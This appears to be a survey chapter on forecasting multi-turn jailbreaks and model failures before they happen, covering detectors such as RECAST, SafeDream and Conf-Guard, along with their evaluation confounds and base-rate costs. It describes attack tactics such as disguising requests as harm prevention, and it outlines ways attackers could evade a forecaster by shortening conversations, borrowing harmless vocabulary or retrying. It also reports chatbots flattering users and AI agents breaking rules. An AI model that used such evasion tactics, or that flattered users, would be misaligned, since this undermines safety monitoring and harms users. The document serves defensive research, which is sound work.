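Raising RECAST's threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the false positive rate from 18.6% to 9.8%, but it also reduced recall from 91.8% to 85.7% and lead time from 3.32 turns to 2.07. With a single threshold, error rates varied widely by subject. For privacy violations, RECAST anticipated 94.3% of failures but raised false alerts in 24.6% of harmless conversations. For chemical and biological harm, the figures were 77.1% and 4.5%.

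Recall rose from 79.4% in conversations of up to three turns to 93.2% in those of eight turns or more, while the false positive rate rose from 5.3% to 19.3%.

RECAST's average lead of 2.41 turns is not directly comparable with SafeDream's, which is half as long, because the two averages treat late alerts differently. Lin and colleagues include only failures that RECAST warned about in time, while SafeDream's average also counts late alerts, as negative leads. If a forecaster had leads of 3, 2, 1 and −2 turns on four attacks, its average would be 2 by RECAST's method and 1 by SafeDream's.

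The timing of an alert within a turn also matters. SafeDream forecasts before the model replies, so an alert at turn 4 can stop the reply at turn 4. RECAST forecasts after reading the reply, so the first reply that an alert at turn 4 can stop is the one at turn 5. A two-turn lead from RECAST therefore gives a developer the same opportunity to intervene as a one-turn lead from SafeDream.

### What RECAST learns from earlier turns

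In one pair of conversations about vehicle theft, the harmful version began with four turns about theft trends and anti-theft technology. RECAST then estimated an 89.8% chance that the model would not fail within three turns. At the fifth turn, the user asked a question that connected the earlier answers and moved the conversation closer to a harmful request. RECAST lowered its estimate to 15.0%, and put the chance of a failure in two turns at 41.3% and in three turns at 42.0%. The model gave its first harmful reply two turns later.

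When the researchers removed the third turn and ran the forecast again, the risk score at turn 5 fell from 0.85 to 0.004, so the alert depended on earlier turns in this case. In the harmless version, RECAST still gave a 99.5% chance of no failure within three turns. However, the model had already refused some requests in that version, so the forecast may have reflected those refusals as well as the direction of the conversation.

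The average scores suggest that most of the evidence appears late. At the earliest of four positions before the failure, harmful conversations had an average risk score of 0.21 and harmless ones 0.06. By the last position, the gap had grown from 0.15 to 0.69.

A plain transformer of the same size, trained on the same data, did nearly as well at catching failures:

| Forecaster | Recall | False positive rate |
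|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 86.1% | 22.8% |
| Plain transformer, same size as RECAST | 87.4% | 17.9% |
| RECAST without recent changes | 81.3% | 19.4% |
| RECAST without long-term memory | 80.8% | 18.3% |
| RECAST without changes in the risk state | 80.2% | 19.1% |
| Full RECAST | 88.3% | 12.3% |

RECAST's main advantage is its lower false positive rate. Strangely, removing any one component in the ablations made it worse than the plain transformer on both measures. This shows that this particular design performs worse when a component is missing, but not that each component is useful by itself.

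### RECAST against live attacks

Lin and colleagues also ran automated attacks against GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, ending each conversation at RECAST's first alert. They used four attack methods, two of which had contributed to RECAST's training data. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over the three models. The last column adds Qwen3Guard, a filter that checks the remaining replies.

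| Attack methods | No defence | RECAST | RECAST and Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included in training | 62.2% | 36.6% | 32.3% |
| Not included in training | 80.8% | 55.3% | 48.5% |

RECAST reduced the success rate of every attack method on every model, by between 28% and 44%. The reduction was 41% for familiar methods and 32% for new ones, which means much of what it learned carried over to the new methods.

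These reductions are much smaller than a recall of 88.3% would imply. If RECAST had warned about 88.3% of failures in the live tests, only about one in eight successful attacks would have remained, but nearly two-thirds remained across all four methods. Several differences between the dataset and the live tests could explain the gap. The researchers had lengthened the conversations in the dataset by adding turns before the failure, which gave RECAST more time to raise an alert. The live attacks also pursued 960 aims from other benchmarks. Some attack methods were new, but this explains only part of the gap, because RECAST did far worse than 88.3% even on familiar methods.

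Forecasting also gave RECAST no advantage over THRD, a system that assesses the current risk by combining the risk of each turn with signals from the conversation history, and needs no training. THRD reduced the overall attack success rate from 71.5% to 45.7%, and RECAST reduced it to 45.9%. Adding Qwen3Guard to RECAST lowered it to 40.4%.

### Other detectors that use the history

Many systems that track a conversation try to detect attacks but don't estimate when they will succeed. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes several, including G-Guard, which uses a graph to connect signs of intent across turns, and TurnGate, which looks for the earliest turn at which the conversation would give the user a harmful capability. The paper argues that detectors like these lack an explicit definition of what sequence of events counts as a violation, and proposes rules that a computer can check.

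Three other detectors from 2026 differ in what they target. DeepContext, from the security vendor Highflame, appeared in February. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presented a detector from the security company Zscaler in June. Conf-Guard, by Zhang and colleagues, followed in November.

| System | Event | How the paper measures timing |
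|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | Compliance | Average lead over attacks, with late alerts as negative numbers |
| RECAST | Compliance | Average lead over failures with a timely alert |
| DeepContext | Malicious intent | Average turn of detection, counted from the start |
| Hu and colleagues' detector | Intent or compliance, depending on the dataset | No measurement |
| Conf-Guard, checking replies | Compliance | No lead |
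| Conf-Guard, checking user messages | Malicious intent | No lead |

DeepContext has almost the same structure as CRAFT, but it uses a version of BERT to convert each user message into an embedding. The final classifier takes both the running summary and the latest embedding as input, so that a long harmless history doesn't obscure a blatant request. On 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, DeepContext had a recall of 83% and a precision of 86%, which implies a false positive rate of about 3.5%. Its F1 was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best of the nine other filters tested. It takes about 19 milliseconds per turn.

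The detector flagged attacks after an average of 4.24 turns. The researchers didn't mark when, or whether, the model complied, so we can't tell from this average how much warning the detector gave. The attacks had a median length of seven turns, so many of the alerts probably came before the attack ended, but some may have come after a harmful reply. A detector can also get a lower average by missing difficult attacks. Qwen3Guard averaged 3.12 turns but caught only 36% of attacks, and Albrethsen and colleagues think it mostly detected obvious ones.

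Hu and colleagues' detector uses two transformers. One summarises each turn separately, and the other processes the summaries together and can also draw on individual words. This takes less computation than processing the whole conversation as one long text. On 14,038 conversations, the detector had an F1 of 0.939, with a recall of 92.1% and a false positive rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same task, had a recall of 78.3% and a false positive rate of 5.8%.

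Those are excellent results for detection, but they don't show how early the detector could give a warning. It reads the whole conversation except the model's final reply, and in some of the test conversations the harmful request appears in the last user message. Hu and colleagues define a way to score the detector turn by turn but don't report any results for it. The detector also gave later turns much more attention weight in jailbreaks than in harmless conversations. This suggests that it relies on evidence an early forecast wouldn't have, although attention weights are only a rough guide to what a model uses.

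### What Conf-Guard guarantees

Conf-Guard is a method for setting a threshold on any score that a developer can calculate during a conversation. The developer first collects n malicious conversations and marks the point by which each should have been stopped. To stop a share γ of attacks in time, Conf-Guard chooses the least strict threshold that would have stopped at least (n + 1) × γ of the collected conversations in time. With 60 conversations and a target of 90%, this is 61 × 0.9 = 54.9, so the threshold has to stop at least 55 of them in time.

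The threshold comes with a conformal guarantee that Conf-Guard will stop the next malicious conversation in time with a probability of at least γ, whatever the quality of the score. When Conf-Guard checks replies, "in time" means before the user sees an unsafe reply.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new conversation and the collected ones are like draws from the same pool, so their order carries no information. The turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable, so the guarantee still holds if an attacker changes tactics from one message to the next. But it no longer applies if attackers adopt new methods after the developer has chosen the threshold.

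The guarantee also holds only on average, over the whole mixture of attacks and the random choice of which conversations the developer collected, so one type of attack could still succeed much more often than 1 − γ. It doesn't limit false refusals, so a system that stopped every conversation immediately would satisfy it. When the number of malicious conversations, n, is below 19, stopping every conversation immediately is the only way to meet a 95% target, because (n + 1) × 0.95 is then greater than n.

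The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on the score. Zhang and colleagues combined existing safety classifiers with a measure of how unusual a message or reply is compared with harmless ones. Most of these scores use only the current turn, so Conf-Guard applies a carefully chosen threshold at every turn but often does not account for how the conversation developed.

When the system checked replies and stopped 5% of harmless conversations, between 3.4% and 12.5% of attacks written by language models still succeeded. On two datasets based on attacks written by people, 19.8% and 47.2% succeeded. For the harder of these two, at the same 5% false refusal rate, the guarantee covered fewer than half of the attacks (γ = 0.445). A developer who wanted to guarantee stopping 95% of them would have to interrupt many more harmless conversations.

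The researchers also deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption by choosing thresholds using ten attack strategies and testing those thresholds on three others. The share of attacks stopped in time still reached the promised level in most cases, but not all.

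## How much early signal remains after controlling for length and topic

If the harmful and harmless conversations in a jailbreak dataset differ in length, topic or author, a forecaster can score well by learning those differences instead of early signs of trouble. In June 2026, Ozmen and Majumdar used their own data to show how large this effect can be.

They reasoned that an attacker has to move a conversation towards a forbidden subject, and that the conversation's path through embedding space might show this movement before any single message looks dangerous.

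### Attacks as paths

In all 7,525 simulated attacks, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B played the attacker, with forbidden aims taken from three safety benchmarks. After each reply, a judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored how fully the reply achieved the aim. Once a score passed 0.8 out of 1, the attack counted as a success and the conversation ended. An attack that hadn't succeeded after eight turns counted as a failure.

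The overall success rate was 69.6%. It was 48% against gpt-oss-120b, 69% against Llama 3.1 8B, 80% against Mistral Small 3.2 and 81% against Qwen 2.5 7B.

The researchers turned messages into numbers in two ways. One counts the words in a message and gives more weight to rare ones, and the other uses a modern embedding model. They then calculated 13 kinds of path feature, including these three:

- Path length is the total distance between consecutive messages. If three messages lie at (0, 0), (3, 4) and (3, 0), the steps are 5 and 4 long, so the path length is 9.
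- The longest decline is the longest run of steps in which one of the numbers never rises. For the values 5, 4, 2, 3, 1, it is two steps.
- Outlier timing measures whether unusually high or low values come early or late in the conversation.

Ozmen and Majumdar interpret long declines as the target model gradually conceding, but they didn't test this. In the word-count version, a word that appears only once also produces a long decline, because its count never rises again.

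### A score that came from counting turns

Simple classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991 when given whole conversations, but the number of turns is nearly enough to determine the outcome. Failed attacks all lasted eight turns, which was the limit, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. Labelling every eight-turn attack a failure and every shorter one a success would therefore misclassify only the attacks that succeeded on the last turn.

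Removing the turn count from the inputs made almost no difference. Path length grows with every message, so the classifiers used it as a substitute.

Nobody could apply this rule during a conversation, because a forecaster doesn't know how long the attack will last. The researchers also set the limit themselves, and some failures would presumably have become successes under a higher one.

To estimate how much of the score came from length, Ozmen and Majumdar used this formula:

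AUROC = Φ( √((a² + b²) / 2) )

Here a is the distance between successful and failed attacks in length, and b is the distance between them in the shape of the path, both in standard deviations. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability. An AUROC of 0.991 requires a combined distance of 3.35, and the AUROC of 0.700 after controlling for length requires b = 0.74. That leaves a = 3.27, so length accounts for about 95% of the squared combined distance.

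The 95% is only a rough summary. The formula assumes that length varies equally among successes and failures, but the failures all had the same length. The two AUROC values also come from different sets of conversations.

### Six turns each

To control for length, the researchers kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut each one to its first six. This left 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9% were successful attacks. AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the classifier and its input features. Word counts worked about as well as the embedding model.

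Precision was about 0.3, so roughly 30% of the attacks that triggered an alert succeeded, compared with 22% of all attacks. Recall was 66% to 69%, which implies false alerts in 40% to 46% of failed attacks at that precision.

The researchers then removed turns from the end and retrained the classifiers. The table shows results for logistic regression on word counts and for the content filter Llama Guard 4.

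| Turns visible | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Llama Guard AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.697 | 31.8% | 72.1% | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.668 | 31.6% | 63.6% | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 31.5% | 60.3% | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 26.6% | 59.3% | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 30.7% | 59.3% | 0.488 |

With two turns visible, the classifier keeps a little over half of its advantage over guessing. The test set contains only about 130 successful attacks, so the margin of error on the classifier's score of 0.609 is roughly 0.06. The early signal is probably real but weak.

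The six-turn score isn't purely a forecast, because the classifier's input includes the harmful reply from any attack that succeeded at turn 6. With five turns or fewer, the input doesn't include the final reply of any successful attack.

### Only the attacks that lasted

Even after conversations are cut to the same length, the sample is unrepresentative because it includes only attacks that lasted at least six turns. Nearly all of the roughly 2,290 failed attacks lasted that long, but only about 640 of the 5,240 successful ones (12%) did, because the other 88% had succeeded by turn 5.

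The two-turn score therefore applies only to attacks that will still be running at turn 6, and a forecaster can't identify those at turn 2. The test leaves out attacks that succeed at turn 3 or 4, which include many of the ones most important to catch.

This selection could bias the result in either direction. The test understates what a forecaster could do if quick successes show clear signs from the start, and overstates it if some models comply so readily that nothing unusual happens beforehand.

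A better test would be based on the hazard. At each turn, it would include every attack that is still running and has not yet succeeded, and measure how well the forecaster predicts which ones will succeed within the next turn or two. The forecaster would not be given the conversation's final length. The researchers could run this test on the conversations they already have.

The classifier could also use the target model's identity as a shortcut. The features include the model's own messages, so the classifier might partly identify which model is replying and learn how often attacks on it succeed. Success rates range from 48% to 81% across targets, so this could affect the classifier's score, and scoring each target separately would show how much.

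### Attacks without ordinary users

Ozmen and Majumdar suggest using their classifier to flag jailbreaks in progress. However, every conversation in the data is an attack, so the results don't show how often the classifier would raise false alerts in ordinary use.

The comparison with Llama Guard also doesn't show that content filters fail early in a conversation. Meta built Llama Guard to recognise harmful content, but this test measures how well a system predicts which attacks will succeed, so even a perfect detector of attacks could do no better than guessing.

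The path classifier was also trained on more than 2,000 examples of this exact task, while Llama Guard was trained on none. A text classifier trained on the same prefixes would be a fairer comparison. With all six turns visible, Llama Guard's alerts were more precise, at 42.5%, but it caught only 24.2% of successful attacks.

### Who wrote the harmless conversations

Other jailbreak forecasters do learn from harmless conversations, but language models wrote many of these. For SafeDream, Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the topic of each attack's first message and had it write a harmless conversation of similar length. This controls for topic and length but not for author, because automated agents produced the attacks by adapting to a model's replies. In the matched Wikipedia pairs, by contrast, human editors wrote both conversations on the same talk page.

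A classifier can easily seem to give early warning when it is only detecting differences in who wrote the messages. If the attacking agents usually begin by explaining who they are and why they are asking, while the users simulated by GPT-4o just ask a question, a classifier could raise an alert after the first message of nearly every attack. It would have high recall, few false positives and the longest possible lead time on this data, but it would flag real people who explain themselves and miss attackers who don't.

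Yan and colleagues also screened the harmless conversations with the same three safety classifiers that label harmful replies, and replaced any conversation that contained a flagged turn. Real harmless conversations sometimes set off a safety classifier, so this screening probably makes SafeDream's measured false positive rate lower than it would be in use.

One result suggests that SafeDream doesn't rely mainly on who wrote the conversation. An obvious difference in style should be visible in single turns, but the network that processed each turn separately did little better than guessing. However, that network received SafeDream's short summary of each turn, which may omit most of the style. Training a classifier on the first user message alone would test this more directly.

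For RECAST, Lin and colleagues kept the harmless conversations closer to the attacks. One language model identified the turns that contributed to the harmful outcome, and another rewrote them with a safe purpose. The remaining turns stayed close to the originals. This is a stricter control than matching the topic, but the prompt had the rewriting model choose one of four themes: defensive analysis, governance, risk assessment or mitigation planning. A forecaster could learn to treat the vocabulary of those themes as a sign of safety.

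Lin and colleagues also had a model lengthen the conversations by inserting turns. They told it to expand the build-up in harmful conversations without reaching the harmful goal too early, and to add technical detail to harmless ones without ever leading to harm. Because these instructions differed, the inserted turns may reveal the label, as well as making the average lead longer.

RECAST's average risk score rises as the failure approaches, whereas a pure authorship cue would be visible from the start. This suggests that the forecaster learned more than authorship. However, its training explicitly rewards scores that rise towards a failure, so the rise is not independent evidence of growing danger.

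### Recognising the dataset

A conversation's label can be predictable from its source, even when people wrote the conversation. In the test set that Hu and colleagues used for their jailbreak detector, about 81% of the harmless conversations come from four general chat collections, and none of the attacks do. The training set also includes harmless conversations from these four collections.

Hu and colleagues removed duplicates and added more than 1,200 synthetic harmless conversations, many of which resemble attacks in structure or discuss security. But they report a single false positive rate for all harmless conversations, so the rate for these difficult ones is unknown. A version of the detector that ignored the order of turns had an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.987 for the full system. Most of the difference between attacks and harmless conversations can therefore be detected without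 tracking how a conversation develops.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how the source of prompts affects classifiers that detect malicious ones. The data came from 18 collections, including six with only malicious prompts and five with only harmless ones. A classifier using Llama 3.1 8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.996 when trained and tested on prompts from the same collections, but 0.912 when tested on collections absent from its training data. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

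Another of Fomin's classifiers identified which collection a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin tried seven standard ways to reduce dependence on the collection, and none closed the gap. Fomin tested only single prompts, so the effect could be larger or smaller for conversations, but jailbreak forecasters need the same test.

### Labels from automated judges

Automated judges supply most of the labels in these studies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares such judges with people on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of harmful replies, with a precision of 83.5%. Three general language models caught between 6% and 65%. Adding a refusal sentence before an otherwise unchanged harmful reply reversed their verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases.

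These errors also affect how early an alert appears to be. Suppose a model first complies at turn 4, but the judge misses that reply and flags the one at turn 6. An alert at turn 5 then counts as one turn early, when it was one turn late. A judge that flags too much makes timely alerts look late.

In Ozmen and Majumdar's data, a conversation ends when the judge marks the attack as successful, so a mistaken success verdict both mislabels the conversation and shortens it. The judge checks up to eight replies per attack, so even a small error rate per reply could mislabel a substantial share of failed attacks as successes. The judge was also one of the four target models, so it may have scored its own replies differently from the others'.

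Using several judges only partly solves the problem. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which presents a defence against multi-turn attacks, reports only moderate correlations between judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels and finds them only slightly more accurate than chance. For several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were often wrong.

Only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful have human labels. These were difficult cases, so accuracy on typical replies should be higher. But a majority vote like the one Yan and colleagues used can't correct an error that most judges share.

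Lin and colleagues had people check the labels on 1,000 responses, and the checkers agreed with just over 86% of them. The researchers corrected the errors, but the unchecked labels presumably have a similar error rate.

### What a convincing test needs

In the PsychoPass data, unlike the others, the same attacker used the same method in both the successful and the failed conversations, so a difference in who wrote them can't explain the AUROC of 0.61 after two turns. That score may therefore be a more realistic estimate of the early signal than the scores above 0.9 on other data, although it measures only how well successful attacks can be distinguished from failed ones.

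A convincing test of early warning would need these controls:

1. The same kinds of users would produce the harmful and harmless conversations, with the same model replying. The labels would depend on what happened, not on what a writer had instructions to produce.
2. At each turn, the test would include every conversation still running, and the forecaster would have no information from later turns. This requires enough conversations of each length. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, has a more even spread from two to six turns than earlier ones.
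3. Researchers would compare the forecaster with simple baselines that use only the turn number so far, the topic, the target model, the first message or the number of refusals. A forecaster can legitimately use all of these in practice, but it should add something to them.
4. Whole data sources, attack methods and forbidden aims would be absent from training. Ozmen and Majumdar ran two attacks for each aim, so a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set.
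5. People would check when the first harmful reply came in a sample of conversations, and the researchers would report the judge's precision and recall.
6. The test conversations would contain no artificially inserted turns.
7. Researchers would measure the false positive rate on real conversations, including harmless ones about sensitive subjects, and calculate precision at a realistic base rate.

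## What carries over from online discussions to conversations with a model

No published study appears to have run a forecaster trained on human arguments on conversations with a model, which would be the most direct test of whether derailment research helps with language models. None appears to have tested a jailbreak forecaster on unfiltered user logs either.

Derailment forecasters might well do poorly if applied directly to conversations with a model. They learn the signs of growing hostility, whereas Allan Brooks and ChatGPT agreed more and more warmly as their conversation went wrong. CRAFT would probably have rated that conversation as low risk. Forecasters can do worse even when moved from one human community to another. The text-only forecaster that Yuan and colleagues tested did much worse on GitHub when trained on Wikipedia than when trained on GitHub.

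The summary-based method from *Toxicity Ahead* would be the easiest to try because it needs no training. It could process chat logs with reworded prompts.

### The nearest tests

*When Evidence is Sparse* applies one forecaster design to five very different datasets. Three contain dialogues about customer support, booking appointments and donating to charity. In the other two, AI agents use software tools or carry out tasks in a text-based simulated world. The researchers trained a separate forecaster on each dataset, using only the final outcomes as labels.

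The baseline resembles the dynamic training of 2021, in which every prefix gets the label of the whole conversation. The improved version first learns from complete conversations how much each turn contributes to the outcome. A second network learns to estimate those contributions from the prefix alone, and the forecaster combines the largest contributions so far with the baseline's estimate. With a simple threshold, the best accuracy rose from 69.5% to 81.3% in customer support and from 68.9% to 79.7% in appointment booking, but by only two to three points on the other datasets.

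The design therefore carries over to a new setting if the forecaster can be trained on outcomes from that setting. The study doesn't show that a forecaster trained on one dataset works on another.

The evidence came late in all five settings. Three language models rated how relevant each turn was to the eventual failure, and only 5% to 11% of turns got a high rating. On average, the first of these came 59% to 84% of the way through the conversation. The raters already knew the conversation had failed, so a forecaster would find these turns harder to recognise.

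In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a test on real users. They study replies in which a chatbot could encourage an unhealthy attachment to itself, for example by flattering the user, claiming to have feelings or tempting the user to keep chatting. In one experiment, they took 90 opening messages, half real and half rewritten from real ones, and had three models answer each. A simulated user then continued every conversation for three more exchanges.

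When the first reply contained a particular kind of violation, the same kind appeared again in the next three replies 82.4% of the time, compared with 45.9% when the first reply was clean. The first reply clearly helps predict later violations, but the higher figure measures how often a violation recurs, not how well the first one can be predicted. The opening messages were also likely to provoke violations, and they may continue to do so whatever the model says first.

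The clean cases are more relevant to forecasting. In these, 25.6% of second replies contained the violation, rising to 31.5% of fourth replies. If every case had an independent 25.6% risk at each turn, about 59% would have had a violation within three turns, but only 45.9% did. The violations must therefore have been concentrated in some of the cases.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found that risky model behaviour clusters within conversations in the DelusionEval dataset. This means some conversations are riskier than others, which a forecaster could use, but neither result shows that the difference is visible before the first violation.

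### The task and the decision

The formal task carries over with little change. The main difference is how far ahead the forecaster looks. Derailment forecasters estimate whether an attack will ever occur in a discussion, while RECAST, the jailbreak forecaster, estimates whether the model will fail within three turns.

Lin and colleagues found that widening the window from one turn to three raised recall from 83.3% to 88.3% and cut the false positive rate from 18.2% to 12.3%. Widening it further to five turns increased the average error in the predicted time of failure from 0.31 turns to 0.43.

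The standard scoring rule carries over too, along with its tendency to produce more false alerts in longer conversations.

Separating the risk estimate from the decision to warn makes sense for both online discussions and conversations with a model. The trained decision rule in *When Evidence is Sparse* lets an operator choose earlier or more cautious alerts without retraining. It beat other trained rules by 3% to 42% on a combined measure of accuracy and earliness. Kim and colleagues warn that their own rule, which delays some alerts, would need careful adaptation outside online arguments, where escalation and recovery may look different.

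### Politeness and purpose

The cues from the first Wikipedia study are much less likely to carry over. Blunt questions, for example, presumably work as a cue because people's irritation shows in their wording before they attack anyone. Someone attempting a jailbreak needn't be irritated and has good reason to be polite. In Red Queen, one of the attack methods Lin and colleagues used, the user disguises a harmful request by claiming to want to prevent harm.

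None of the jailbreak studies described so far shows that greetings or hedges signal safety. The closest human counterpart to a jailbreak attempt is the game of Diplomacy, where players also hide their intentions. Their messages gave only weak clues to a coming betrayal.

A message's purpose may be a better guide than its tone to whether a conversation will go wrong. Using speech acts such as complaining and criticising as features helped derailment forecasters transfer from Wikipedia to GitHub. Purpose also matters for persona drift, since a model's replies to practical requests tend to be close to its usual assistant character. But these purposes differ from those in an argument, so a forecaster would have to learn them from conversations with models.

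### How much the history adds

The latest message contains much of the evidence in both online discussions and conversations with a model. Gemma2 lost only about two points of accuracy on ChangeMyView when it read each comment on its own, and the latest user message explained more than half of the variation in a reply's position on the Assistant Axis.

Something similar seems to be true of jailbreaks. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) reports that successful attacks often worked just as well with only about the most recent half of their messages. But this result concerns what makes a model comply, and an early forecaster has to make its prediction before those final messages arrive.

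Conversation history still improves the forecasts. When Tran and colleagues hid the earlier comments from Gemma2, the share of all conversations in which it wrongly withdrew a correct alert rose from 6.6% to 14.7%. RECAST also missed more failures and raised more false alerts without its long-term memory. The two experiments don't show whether history matters more in online discussions or in conversations with a model, because RECAST could still read recent turns while Gemma2 had only one comment.

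### Two uses of simulated futures

Researchers in both fields simulate what might happen next, but Kim and colleagues use the simulations to delay alerts, while Yan and colleagues use them in SafeDream to raise alerts earlier.

These simulations provide different parts of the same forecast. The risk at the next turn depends on what the user might say and how the model would respond:

risk = sum over possible messages m of P(the user sends m) × P(harmful reply | m)

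Suppose a model would comply with 60% of hostile messages and never fail on harmless ones. The risk at a given point in a conversation is 30% if half of users would send a hostile message there, but 0.6% if only 1% would. SafeDream's imagined futures would look equally alarming in both cases, because they don't account for how likely an attack is. Kim and colleagues' simulations are meant to represent likely replies, but researchers can't test how the people in an online argument would respond.

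A forecaster for conversations with a model could be designed to issue an alert earlier only when a hostile message is both likely to be sent and likely to succeed.

### What a model's operator can do

A model's operator has more to forecast from than a forum moderator, who sees only the participants' words. The operator controls one of the participants, the model, and can read its activations, sample its next replies and rerun the conversation with something changed.

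*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads activations while the model is writing a reply. For each token, it calculates three scores:

- *f* estimates whether harmful text is about to begin.
- *c* measures how much the reply resembles safe or supportive answers.
- *r* measures how far the reply has moved in an unsafe direction, compared with safe answers to the same prompt.

The monitor combines them into a single score, g = f − αc + βr, where α and β are fixed weights. It then smooths the result so that a single odd token has less effect:

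m_t = 0.3 × g_t + 0.7 × m_(t−1)

If the smoothed score was 1 and the new token scores 3, the smoothed score rises to 1.6. The monitor raises an alert when the smoothed score reaches a threshold. Subtracting *c* serves much the same purpose as looking for a "way out" of an argument, since it prevents some alerts about replies that are intense but safe.

The monitor increased response time by only 2.3%, compared with 79.4% for a separate safety model that checks the text as it appears. After learning from explicitly harmful text, it also transferred to a dialogue dataset where the harm is often implicit, with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for the separate safety model. But these AUROCs use the score at the end of each reply, so they measure detection rather than forecasting. The monitor's forecasts also cover only the rest of the current reply, not later turns.

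Sampling could extend the forecast to later turns. An operator could copy the conversation, add several possible user messages and have the actual model answer each one. The operator would need to simulate only the user, whereas a forum forecaster has to simulate every participant. Ding and colleagues copied long coding sessions in a similar way, but not to raise alerts.

Repeated sampling could also provide labels for individual turns, which are hard to get for arguments between people. An operator could continue the same prefix 100 times with simulated users and count the failures. If 20 continuations failed, the prefix would have an estimated risk of 20%, although the accuracy of that estimate would depend on how closely the simulated users resembled real ones.

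Finally, an operator can change one message and rerun the conversation. The first Wikipedia study couldn't show whether a greeting prevents a fight. With a model, an operator can add or remove the greeting and compare many replies. This clearly shows how the greeting affects the next reply, but its effect on later turns is harder to measure because a real user might have responded differently to the changed conversation.

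### When attackers adapt

Someone attacking a model has a reason to learn what triggers a forecaster's alerts and avoid it, while Wikipedia editors don't usually try to hide a coming argument.

Lin and colleagues tested RECAST on unfamiliar attack methods, including X-Teaming, which refines its attack as it goes. However, none of the attackers in the study tried to adapt to RECAST itself.

An attacker could shorten the conversation, since RECAST misses more failures in short ones, or borrow the vocabulary of risk assessment and governance, which appeared in many of RECAST's harmless training examples. The attacker could also try again. With RECAST in place, 45.9% of attacks succeeded. If attempts were independent, three attempts would have an 84% chance of at least one success. Attempts at the same goal probably aren't independent, so the real figure should be lower, but a test that allows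 only one attempt still makes the forecaster look more effective than it is.

Unintended persona drift is more like an online argument in this respect, because the user isn't trying to evade anything. Cues from past conversations might therefore stay useful for longer, at least until the developer replaces the model. Huang and colleagues found that Grok 3 violated 67.3% of their checks on opening messages, while Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, violated 13.8%. A forecaster trained on the older model could greatly overestimate the risk with the newer one.

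### Do jailbreak forecasters measure recovery?

Tran and colleagues' recovery metric rewards a forecaster for withdrawing false alerts. Lin and colleagues don't report it, and part of RECAST's training rewards risk scores that keep rising towards a failure. SafeDream's running total can fall after harmless turns, but its main results cover recall, false positives and lead, none of which rewards such a fall.

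Researchers could calculate recovery from estimates that these systems already produce. A high score would help an operator who wants to lift a restriction once the danger has passed.

A model can also return to normal after a failure, a kind of recovery the derailment datasets don't capture because they stop at the attack. Models didn't often recover this way in Huang and colleagues' experiment with simulated users. After a violation in the first reply, the same violation appeared in 67% to 69% of replies at each of the next three turns.

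Asking a model to double-check its answer might help. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents that had broken a rule often corrected themselves when asked to do this, while those that had followed it generally kept their answer 80% to 100% of the time. But GLM, one of the models tested, tended to stick to answers that broke the rule and abandon correct ones.

### How many alerts would be correct

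RECAST's test data contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, so nearly 88% of its alerts on that data would be correct. In ordinary use, failures should be much rarer. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 ends badly. In a million conversations, RECAST would raise timely alerts in 883 of the 1,000 that end badly and false alerts in about 122,900 of the 999,000 that don't, so about 0.7% of its alerts would be correct.

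A count published by Huang and colleagues can replace the assumed rate. They searched WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, for conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply followed their rules but a later one broke them. They confirmed 229 such conversations out of 55,207, or about 0.4%.

That figure is probably too low even for the violations they studied. They were looking for casual chat, so they stopped checking a conversation as soon as the user asked for something else, such as information. Only 5,314 conversations had a later message that passed this filter, and the rate among those was 4.3%.

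The table applies RECAST's recall of 88.3% and false positive rate of 12.3% to each of these rates.

| Conversations | Base rate | Correct alerts | False alerts per correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAST's test data | 50% | 87.8% | 0.14 |
| WildChat, casual chat after the first turn | 4.3% | 24.4% | 3 |
| WildChat, all 55,207 | 0.4% | 2.9% | 33 |
| Assumed rate | 0.1% | 0.7% | 139 |

The WildChat rows show how much the base rate matters, not how RECAST would perform on that data. Lin and colleagues trained RECAST to forecast jailbreaks, but about 70% of the violations that Huang and colleagues first confirmed were flattery or attempts to prolong the conversation. The public version of WildChat also leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, so it can't give a realistic jailbreak rate. Serious failures could easily be rarer than 1 in 1,000.

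RECAST's false positive rate might be lower in ordinary use, because its harmless test conversations were deliberately similar to attacks. But it would have to fall from 12.3% to about 0.09%, with no loss of recall, for half of RECAST's alerts to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

### Which responses are cheap enough

An operator can tolerate many false alerts if acting on them does little harm. With 139 false alerts for each correct one, a response is worthwhile only if the good it does when needed is more than 139 times the harm it does when not needed. Showing a helpline number to avoid missing a suicidal user might meet that standard, but ending a conversation to prevent flattery almost certainly wouldn't.

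Running the forecaster takes little time or money. RECAST runs in about 48 milliseconds per turn, or 1.4% of the time the model takes to reply. The forecaster in *When Evidence is Sparse* costs less than a thousandth as much per decision as asking GPT-5.2 for a new estimate each time.

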